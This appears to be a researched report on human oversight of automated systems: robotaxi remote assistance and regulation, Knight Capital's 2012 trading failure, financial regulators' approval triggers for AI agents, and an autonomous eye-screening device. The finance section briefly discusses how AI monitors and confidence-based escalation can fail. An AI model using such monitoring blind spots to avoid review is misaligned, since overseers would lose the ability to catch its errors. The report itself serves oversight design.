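In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Most replied that their operators advise the vehicle and never drive it. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gave a typical answer. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that a truck acts on an operator's suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so, and that if nobody answers, it makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

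Waymo's letter to Markey describes the process step by step:

1. The car meets a situation that its software finds ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. The system assigns the request to a free operator who holds the right certification for it.
3. The operator answers a question or suggests a path, for example around an obstacle.
4. The car's software compares the advice with current conditions, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one Waymo video, a car waits for a cyclist to pass before it takes the suggested path.
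5. The operator returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

The car's software controls the driving throughout. Waymo says its operators answer in seconds on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an operator replies. In the terms used earlier, these operators are on call and do not supervise. They don't spend hours watching for a rare fault, so the vigilance decrement should affect them less than it affected Mackworth's participants. But they have only seconds to understand a street they have not been watching.

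A more senior team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, police and towing. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian and stopped in the traffic lane. An operator in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The operator could not have prevented the collision, and Waymo does not design remote assistance for that purpose.

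Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. It can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, and by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's operators can, as a last resort, take control of a stationary or barely moving car and drive it at up to 10 mph. At Motional, another of the seven companies, the car typically stops and proposes a plan, which an operator approves or replaces. If that doesn't work, Motional can send staff to the car, much as a metro's control centre sends a crew to a stalled driverless train.

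According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 operators are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. This ratio can work only if few cars need help at the same moment.

### How a backlog builds

Suppose 800 cars share 70 operators, who take 30 seconds to handle each request. If each car needs help once an hour, the operators receive about 13 requests a minute, enough to occupy six or seven of them at a time. Each operator is busy about 10% of the time, and a car gets its answer in about 30 seconds.

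Now suppose that the lights go out and each car sends another request 3 minutes after its last answer. (The rates are invented, since Waymo does not publish its own.) Seventy operators can answer at most 140 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 5.7 minutes on average. The car drives for 3 of those minutes and spends the rest waiting:

*average response time ≈ 800 × 0.5 / 70 − 3 = 2.7 minutes.*

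This includes the 30 seconds that the operator spends on the request. At any moment, about 380 of the 800 cars are waiting for an answer. The formula applies only when every operator is fully busy, as in the last two rows of this table:

| Driving time between an answer and the next request | How busy the staff are | Average response time | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 9% | 0.5 minutes | 7 |
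| 10 minutes | 54% | 0.5 minutes | 38 |
| 6 minutes | 88% | about 0.5 minutes | about 62 |
| 3 minutes | 100% | 2.7 minutes | 380 |
| 1 minute | 100% | 4.7 minutes | 660 |

The staff can handle most of a large increase in requests with hardly any effect on response times. They fall behind once the driving time between requests drops below about 5.2 minutes, and each further minute lost from driving adds a minute of waiting. A company that monitors only response times would get very little warning. The share of time operators are busy is a better measure because it rises well before the queue forms.

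A real backlog could be worse, because Waymo's 70 operators cover all its cities and not all of them can handle every kind of request. If confusing scenes took 45 seconds each instead of 30, the average response time would rise from 2.7 to 5.6 minutes. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, notes that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. One unanswered request can then hold up several cars, and operators who answer requests in order of arrival may not reach the car causing the jam. Smith says he has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning such requests across the industry.

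Waymo's update reduces the number of requests. In the example, if it doubled the driving time between requests from 3 minutes to 6, the response time would fall back to about 30 seconds without any new staff. However, the update also means that more cars cross dark junctions without a human check. That is reasonable if the operators nearly always confirmed what the car was about to do anyway, which Waymo can find out from its logs.

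But the update is specific to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and needed towing.

Hiring more people would work for any kind of surge, but it is expensive. The company in the example would need at least 115 operators to keep up at the 3-minute rate, and they would be busy only about 6% of the time on an ordinary day. It could instead take some 310 cars off the road, leaving about 490, which is as many as 70 operators can keep up with at that rate. This supports Koopman's argument for suspending service early, while the cars can still get back to their depots without waiting at every junction. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that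 it monitors its operators' workload in real time and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre.

Where a car waits also matters. If the car has pulled over, a long response time only makes the passenger late, but if it is standing in a junction, the delay can hold up an ambulance. Smith has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs at level 3, even if the company calls it level 4.

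### What the companies disclosed

None of the seven companies would disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry. The report argues that cars that frequently need help are less autonomous than their makers claim, and that the public should know how often they need it.

Waymo replied that the number of requests is a trade secret and is not relevant to how well its cars drive, since most requests resolve themselves. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, said that the companies' figures are not comparable and could mislead. Both objections are reasonable if the aim is to rank the companies' software, because a car that requests a check it does not need may be safer than one that never requests any.

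To judge whether 70 operators are enough, a regulator needs to know how many requests reach them in normal and abnormal conditions, and how long each one takes. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This suggests that its software has improved, but a regulator can't calculate the operators' workload from a percentage of interactions. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

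The companies were more forthcoming about latency, the time that data takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator. Markey's report gives these one-way figures in milliseconds:

| Company | Typical | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Waymo, operators in the US | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, operators abroad | 250 | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 to the operator, 80 back | Not given |
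| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The report cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance, and criticises the companies for each setting their own limit.

Latency probably matters less for remote advice than the report implies. A vehicle at 35 mph travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds, which would be serious if someone were steering it remotely. But an operator advising a stationary car takes several seconds to answer, and the car's software is supposed to check the scene again before it moves. During the blackout, the delays that blocked streets lasted minutes. Tesla's is the most important missing latency figure, because its operators can drive the cars remotely.

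Markey also objects that about half of Waymo's operators work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. Waymo answers that it trains them in the road rules of the places they serve and leaves the most complex tasks to its US team. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and is preparing legislation.

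### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, followed such advice and passed a school bus that was loading students, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop. The Waymo, which was empty, was the first vehicle to approach from the opposite direction. It sent an operator the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The operator answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

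The car was already acting correctly when it sent the request, and the human check led it to act wrongly. This is the risk described earlier for reviewers who overrule an accurate system. The car's ability to reject advice was little help. Its software can refuse a path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, because it has its own evidence that the path is unsafe. Here the request concerned something the software was uncertain about, so it presumably had little basis for rejecting the answer.

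In his report, Markey asks whether the operator held a US licence and whether high latency gave them an outdated picture. According to the NTSB, the operator was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing does not explain the mistake. A delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly have mattered either, because the bus was stationary and its arms stayed out. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

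The problem persisted despite a software update. In December 2025, a month before the Austin incident, Waymo announced a recall to update 3,067 cars after some had passed school buses. The NTSB has since begun looking into another case in Austin, from 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

One remedy would be to require a second operator to agree before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. If each operator wrongly answers "no" in 1% of cases and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong in only 1 case in 10,000. Two people looking at the same unclear image will often make the same mistake, so the real benefit would be smaller. Waiting a little longer behind a stop arm does no harm. But if the company applied this rule to every request during a blackout, it would double the operators' work, and the average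 response time in the earlier example would rise from 2.7 to 8.4 minutes. Companies therefore need different rules depending on whether the main danger is a wrong answer or a late one.

### California's rules of April 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, after work that began in 2024. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles or 500,000 for heavy ones.

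Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, so it covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A test of that length can reveal common faults but will probably not include a citywide blackout. The DMV also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle's hardware, software and operations are safe. Operations matter because the company could have too few people to answer the cars' requests for help even if the hardware and software worked as designed.

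The rules distinguish a remote assistant, who gives advice, from a remote driver, who performs some or all of the driving in real time. The company must tell the DMV about both and train them for their tasks. Both must be able to immobilise the vehicle, bring it to a controlled stop and follow instructions from first responders. Both also need a valid driving licence. The DMV has confirmed to the Assembly that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep its operators in the Philippines. Remote drivers of heavy vehicles may drive for no more than 11 hours in a 14-hour shift, but the rules set no such limit for lighter vehicles.

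Since 1 July 2026, a company has had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Officials can also send an electronic "geofencing" message that closes an area to autonomous vehicles. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

A 30-second limit is a large change from 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo said the surge in requests that delayed its answers to the cars during the blackout also slowed its hotline. To meet the limit in the next emergency, a company will need to keep hotline staff free from the cars' requests.

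The limit applies to calls from officials, though, not to requests from cars. The company in the queueing example could answer every official within 30 seconds while 380 of its cars waited in the street. Neither the DMV's summary nor the Assembly's overview mentions a minimum number of operators per car.

New reporting rules will reveal part of the problem. Companies must report how long each "vehicle immobilization" lasted and whether it affected several of their cars at once. The term covers a car that stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it away. The 63 retrievals in San Francisco would probably count if those cars had stopped in such a lane. Most of the 1,593 longer stops probably would not, because the cars moved off once they got an answer. A regulator who relied on these reports could miss a backlog that cleared by itself.

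Police can now issue a notice when an autonomous vehicle breaks a traffic rule, but according to the Assembly's overview, the notice carries no specified penalty. The DMV's new power to restrict a service has more force. Previously, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now also limit a fleet's size, its hours, or the places and weather in which it operates.

The DMV used this power against Waymo on 11 November 2026, when it barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the construction-zone incident had caused no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted freeway trips in its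 other cities.

These cases show that remote operators who wait for requests can't help a car that does not recognise that it needs help, however many operators there are. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June because their software sometimes failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To catch such a fault, somebody would have to watch the cars continuously, or a separate system would have to check their positions against a list of closed roads.

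### UN Regulation 185

In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation 185, the first UN regulation for fully automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. The older Regulation 157 relies on takeover requests to a driver, but the new regulation also allows vehicles with nobody to take over.

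Its working papers, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, separate automated driving features into two types. ADSF-1 has a fallback user, a person who must be ready to take over. The vehicle must keep that person informed enough to do so, and can check where they are looking, for example at the windscreen or a mirror. ADSF-2 has no fallback user, so the vehicle must deal with a failure itself by reaching a "mitigated risk condition", the regulation's term for what other rules call a minimal risk condition.

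The two types differ in how they can respond when a police officer orders the vehicle to pull over. Under a British proposal for the accompanying guidance, an ADSF-1 feature can hand control to the fallback user. Otherwise, the manufacturer can build the response into the driving system, use remote intervention or let the officer drive. In April 2026, the experts recommended omitting one passage of the guidance because the working group had not fully explored how the two types would differ in reaching a mitigated risk condition.

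For both types, the manufacturer must present a safety case and show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system covering the driving system's whole life. The authorities can run their own tests to check the manufacturer's claims, including in conditions the vehicle was not designed for.

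After approval, the manufacturer must monitor how its vehicles perform on the road and report certain events, and each vehicle must record safety data. This monitoring is valuable because a test programme can't include every situation. For example, a company could learn more about remote staffing from one blackout than from months of ordinary driving, if it records when each car sent a request and when it got an answer.

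The regulation also prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. Under draft guidance, normal behaviour, such as waiting to turn across oncoming traffic, is acceptable even if others have to slow down. It would be hard to call it normal for a vehicle to stand in a junction for several minutes until an operator replies, but the guidance cannot add new rules to the regulation.

In May 2026, the working group listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the original text does not address, and asked for three more years to continue its work. A manufacturer can still describe its remote staff in the safety case, but the authority that assesses the case will have no common standard for how many operators a fleet needs, how quickly they must answer, or what a car should do when an operator's answer is wrong.

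## Automated trading and AI agents in finance

A robotaxi may block a street while it waits three minutes for an operator's answer, but an automated trading system that goes wrong can lose its owner $30 million in that time. This happened to Knight Capital, a large US stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. Senior staff noticed a problem as soon as the market opened, but the system went on trading for 45 minutes.

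### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure of Knight Capital's order router, SMARS, in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). SMARS took customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled the originals. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

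Knight had written new code for SMARS because the New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that made Power Peg stop once it had filled an order, and had not retested the function. A server that still had the old code would therefore keep sending orders indefinitely if it received the flag.

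Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

The first warning came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when SMARS began handling orders for pre-market trading. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Someone who understood the first e-mail would have had 89 minutes to fix the server before any harm occurred. Similarly, the event recorder on the Yokohama train registered the broken cable 32 minutes before the crash but did not set off an alarm.

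When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders continuously. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

Senior staff saw a large position building up in an account but could not quickly tell where it was coming from, because the account held trades from several sources. Their main monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not display the account's limits, and showed some wrong figures because it fell behind when trading was heavy.

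The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. Those servers still had Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

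### What each minute of delay cost

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes comes to about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average. The final loss depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares, and the attempted fix probably made the later minutes more expensive than the earlier ones. Still, it gives a rough idea of what different responses would have cost:

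| Response | Time until trading stops | Loss at Knight's average rate |
|---|---|---|
| An automatic limit stops the router | 1 second | $0.17 million |
| An operator gets an alert and disconnects the router at once | 30 seconds | $5 million |
| An operator spends 5 minutes on diagnosis first | 5.5 minutes | $56 million |
| Knight's actual response | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Poor vigilance explains why Knight's staff missed the e-mails, but not why they were slow to disconnect SMARS after the market opened. They spent most of that time diagnosing the fault, which they did not need to do before disconnecting the system. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Without it, an employee had to decide under pressure whether to halt a router that handled about 1% of all trading in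 listed US shares.

With an automatic limit, no one would have had to make that decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The position grew by an average of $148 million a minute, and at that rate it would have passed the limit in less than a second.

A $2 million limit might have stopped legitimate trading on busy days, since the account also held other positions. But even a limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

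### The US market access rule

The SEC had already adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to prevent this kind of accident. The rule applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, who had to comply with most of it from July 2011 and with the rest by the end of November 2011.

The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to block two kinds of order before they reach the market. The first kind would take a customer or the broker as a whole past a preset credit or capital limit. The second kind is erroneous orders, which the broker can identify by their price or size, by the number placed in a short period, or by their duplication of other orders.

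Knight's price check rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best available price, but it didn't apply to orders that customers had placed before the opening auction, including the 212 that caused the trouble. Even if it had applied, it would have missed most of Power Peg's orders, because they were unwanted but normally priced. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it, which would have caught the error whatever the price.

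The rule also requires a broker to review these controls at least once a year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that he did not notice.

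Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data left over from a weekend exercise and the company lost almost $7.5 million. It fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). It had lost about that much in 70 seconds of trading, so its total trading loss was probably a much stronger incentive to improve controls than the penalty.

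### The EU's rules for trading algorithms

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which the European Commission adopted in 2016, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use trading algorithms. The adopted text is more specific than the US rule about what people must do while the algorithms are running.

The regulation requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to that trader to monitor all algorithmic trading in real time. The monitoring system must generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. A firm losing money at Knight's average rate would lose about $850,000 in that time. Staff must respond to alerts "in a timely manner", but the regulation does not set a time limit.

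Firms also need kill functionality, which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. It cannot reverse completed trades. With a fault like Knight's, staff would also have to halt the algorithm or disconnect it, because the server would keep generating new orders after the outstanding ones were cancelled.

Automatic controls must check each order's price, value and volume before it reaches the market, and limit the number of messages the firm sends. A separate throttle counts how many times the firm has applied a trading strategy and, at a preset number, switches the system off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The throttle comes closest to a remedy for Power Peg because it doesn't require anyone to recognise that the repetition is an error.

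Every year, the firm must assess its compliance and produce a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. The assessment includes a stress test with twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. Such a test might have revealed that Knight's monitoring screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

The US and EU requirements differ in how much they depend on an alert operator:

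| Requirement | Does it work if nobody notices the fault? |
|---|---|
| Credit and capital limits (US) | Yes, if the limit blocks orders automatically |
| Checks on price, size and duplicate orders (US) | Yes |
| Limits on price, value, volume and messages (EU) | Yes |
| Throttle on repeated executions (EU) | Yes, but a person must restart the system |
| Real-time monitoring with alerts (EU) | No |
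| Kill functionality (EU) | No, unless the firm also connects it to an automatic trigger |
| Annual reviews (US and EU) | They can't stop a fault in progress, but may find a missing control beforehand |

Automatic controls limit the damage in the first seconds of a fault, and people handle what follows, such as deciding what to do with unwanted shares. People also have to deal with faults that stay within every limit. For instance, an algorithm that makes a slightly bad trade every few seconds might not trigger any control, but a trader who understands the strategy could notice the losses.

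### Approval triggers for AI agents

Engineers can set limits for a trading algorithm because prices and quantities are numbers. An AI agent in a bank may also answer complaints, gather documents or change customer records, and the harm it can do is harder to quantify. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were piloting or using agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

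The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* in June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. The document contains 12 non-binding practices. In the draft, the FSB called for limits on what agents can do and human approval of high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain value.

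The final version puts more emphasis on human oversight. Financial companies should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, and higher-risk uses need closer oversight, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, adds that the level of oversight should also reflect how autonomous, complex and explainable the system is.

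A trigger that checks only single transactions would have the same weakness as Knight's price check. Suppose an agent needs approval for any payment above $10,000, and a fault makes it send 500 payments of $9,000. It pays out $4.5 million without approval. If the bank also requires approval for any payment that would bring the total for an hour above $50,000, the agent can send five payments, worth $45,000, before the sixth needs approval.

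It also matters which system decides that a person is needed. In an independent response to the FSB's consultation, Shankar S quotes examples from the draft in which a person steps in when an AI system's output has a low confidence score, or when software detects that a customer is frustrated. Shankar S objects that the draft classifies oversight without considering whether it is independent of the system being overseen.

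If an AI agent asks for human help only when its confidence is low, it won't ask when it is confidently wrong, just as the Waymo cars that drove into a construction zone did not. A payment limit enforced by the bank's payment system avoids this problem because the system can block a large transfer however confident the agent is. Detecting customer frustration may involve a separate model, but it would still miss a customer who politely accepts a wrong answer.

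The draft also suggests that monitoring at scale may need to be "continuous or performed by AI". An AI monitor can check far more actions than a person can, and its attention does not decline during a shift. But if the monitor and the agent use the same underlying model, they may make the same mistakes. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft warns that shared models and data could lead institutions to behave alike and amplify a downturn. A bank should therefore test its monitor on errors the agent has actually made.

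### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The FSB's draft suggested that companies could adapt their human resources controls to AI agents and treat them as "synthetic employees". The FSB removed this suggestion from the final version and warned that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The comparison between AI agents and junior employees had some practical value. Banks already limit how much money a junior employee can move, and often require a second person to approve large payments. Both controls make sense for an agent, but they also make sense for any other software that can move money.

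Comparing an agent to an employee is less helpful for predicting mistakes. A manager who has watched an employee handle 200 cases well can reasonably trust them with similar ones, partly because people tend to notice when a request makes no sense. An agent with the same record may fail on a case that looks easy to a person. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final text also notes that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank should therefore review an agent's approval triggers before giving it access to a new payment system, even if the agent has worked well for a year.

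An agent's mistake can also affect more cases than an employee's. An employee who misunderstands a policy will mishandle their own cases, but a bank may run hundreds of copies of an agent, all of which would make the same mistake.

### Guidance from the UK and Singapore

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices, on 19 October. It has 20 short case studies and covers agents as well as older forms of AI, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA proposed no new rules because it expects companies to apply the existing ones to AI.

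National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains that the FCA wants human oversight to be meaningful rather than a box-ticking exercise, with trained staff and clear routes for escalating problems. The FCA found that some companies had introduced AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, these companies had no clear route for raising them or challenging decisions. Knight's staff similarly could see the losses but had no instructions for stopping the router.

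One company in the FCA's examples keeps an up-to-date list of signs that a customer may be vulnerable. Its chatbot uses the list to flag customers who may need a human adviser, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This is a sensible way to decide when to involve a human, but only if the chatbot detects the signs. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that the FCA also warns companies against relying too heavily on language models to identify vulnerability without proper testing.

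Suppose the chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day, 300 of them with vulnerable customers. If it has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it flags 240 vulnerable customers and 485 others. Advisers then have 725 conversations to handle instead of 10,000, but 60 vulnerable customers a day do not get help. Reviewing only the flagged conversations would not find them, so the company also needs to check a sample of the rest.

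Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, presented the paper in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (2026). The Paypers reports that the FCA wants companies to report near misses as well as significant AI failures, and thinks agents need continuous assurance. Near-miss reports could be especially useful here. If someone had acted on Knight's 97 e-mails, the incident would have been a near miss, and other brokers could have learned from a report of it without anyone losing money.

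The FCA also plans a framework for agents in finance that will cover their identity, the authority people delegate to them, accountability and how they carry out transactions.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. They require controls, including human oversight, testing and monitoring, in proportion to the risk.

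MAS also accepts that basic policies, such as a ban on entering confidential information, are enough oversight for uses where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* gives proofreading e-mails and summarising internal meetings as examples. Lending decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls. When assessing risk, an institution has to consider both how much autonomy it gives the system and the consequences of an error.

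In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed a framework that could require more safety checks before an AI agent carries out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). MAS intends to consult in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would help.

The FSB, FCA and MAS let each company choose its approval triggers. This flexibility is reasonable, because a suitable payment limit for a large bank could bankrupt a small one. But a company can also set triggers so high that they almost never apply, and a supervisor who wants to object has no equivalent of the EU's five-second rule to cite.

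### The cost of approving every action

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues against requiring human approval for everything an AI agent does in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. He cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent, while the model's usage fees accounted for 20% to 25%.

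This is one example, cited second-hand by an executive at a technology company, and Pan acknowledges that the figures will vary between tasks. But if they are roughly right and oversight makes up 72.5% of the cost, reviewing only a tenth as many actions would cut the bank's total running costs by about 65%, assuming the cost of oversight falls in proportion.

The share of costs alone can't determine whether oversight is worthwhile, because it leaves out the harm that reviewers prevent. Ignoring needless stops, reviewing an action pays for itself when

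*harm from an error > cost of a review ÷ (error rate × hit rate).*

If a review costs $2, the agent makes an error in one action out of 1,000, and reviewers catch 60% of errors, review is worthwhile when an error would cost more than about $3,300. A bank can use this figure to set the payment size above which it requires review. If reviewers become complacent and catch only 20% of errors, the figure rises to $10,000, which is another reason not to make them review every action.

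The regulators answer the cost objection by concentrating oversight where the risk is greatest. Pan largely agrees. He suggests banks consider the effect on the customer, the value at risk, whether the action is reversible, and how uncertain the case is. For example, a large transfer to a new recipient might need approval, while gathering documents within tightly defined permissions might not. He also wants banks to measure whether each checkpoint catches material problems or merely adds delay, though he accepts that some checkpoints may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.

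Delay can be a more serious problem than cost. An agent that needs approval at 2 a.m. may have to wait until someone arrives at 8. A six-hour wait is usually harmless for an ordinary payment to a supplier, but if the agent has detected a thief using a customer's card, it gives the thief six more hours to spend. The bank should let the agent block the card immediately and have a person review the decision afterwards. The customer should also have a quick way to get the card unblocked if the agent was wrong.

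## Medical AI with and without a clinician

A bank can unblock a card within minutes if its AI agent blocked it by mistake, but a patient who goes blind after a screening test misses an eye disease cannot regain their sight. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nevertheless allowed clinics to use an AI system to test for such a disease without a doctor reading the images. Other medical AI systems can do much more but still need a doctor's approval.

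### An eye test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, may cause no symptoms until it is advanced, so people with diabetes should have regular eye exams. An FDA official said in Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* that about half of them do not see an eye doctor every year.

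With IDx-DR, patients with diabetes can be tested for retinopathy at a clinic they already visit. Staff photograph the retinas and upload the pictures. If the quality is good enough, the software checks for more than mild retinopathy. It refers the patient to an eye specialist if it detects this, and otherwise recommends repeating the test in 12 months. It was the first AI system the FDA authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation, according to Muoio in *FDA permits marketing of AI software that autonomously detects diabetic retinopathy*.

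The evidence came from a trial that Abràmoff and colleagues reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Certified photographers also took wider, stereoscopic pictures and cross-sectional scans, which a specialist reading centre graded. The trial could therefore compare IDx-DR with a better examination than the software's own.

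| Measure | Target set beforehand | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (the hit rate) | Above 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without the disease who test negative) | Above 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Patients with usable images | Not given | 96.1% | 94.6% to 97.3% |

The sensitivity met its target, though the interval allows for a true value slightly below it.

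In the trial, 23.8% of participants had more than mild retinopathy. Among 1,000 patients with the same rate of disease and usable images, IDx-DR would detect about 208 of the 238 cases and refer 71 people who did not need it. A flawless eye examination that only half the patients attended would find 119 cases. This comparison is the best argument for the device, but it holds only if enough of the referred patients see a specialist. If only half of the 208 did, 104 would get a diagnosis they could act on, fewer than the 119 found by the eye examination.

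According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the 2022 version of the device is permitted only for adults with diabetes who have not previously been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with one camera, the Topcon NW400. In *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR*, FDA created a new category for the device, "retinal diagnostic software".

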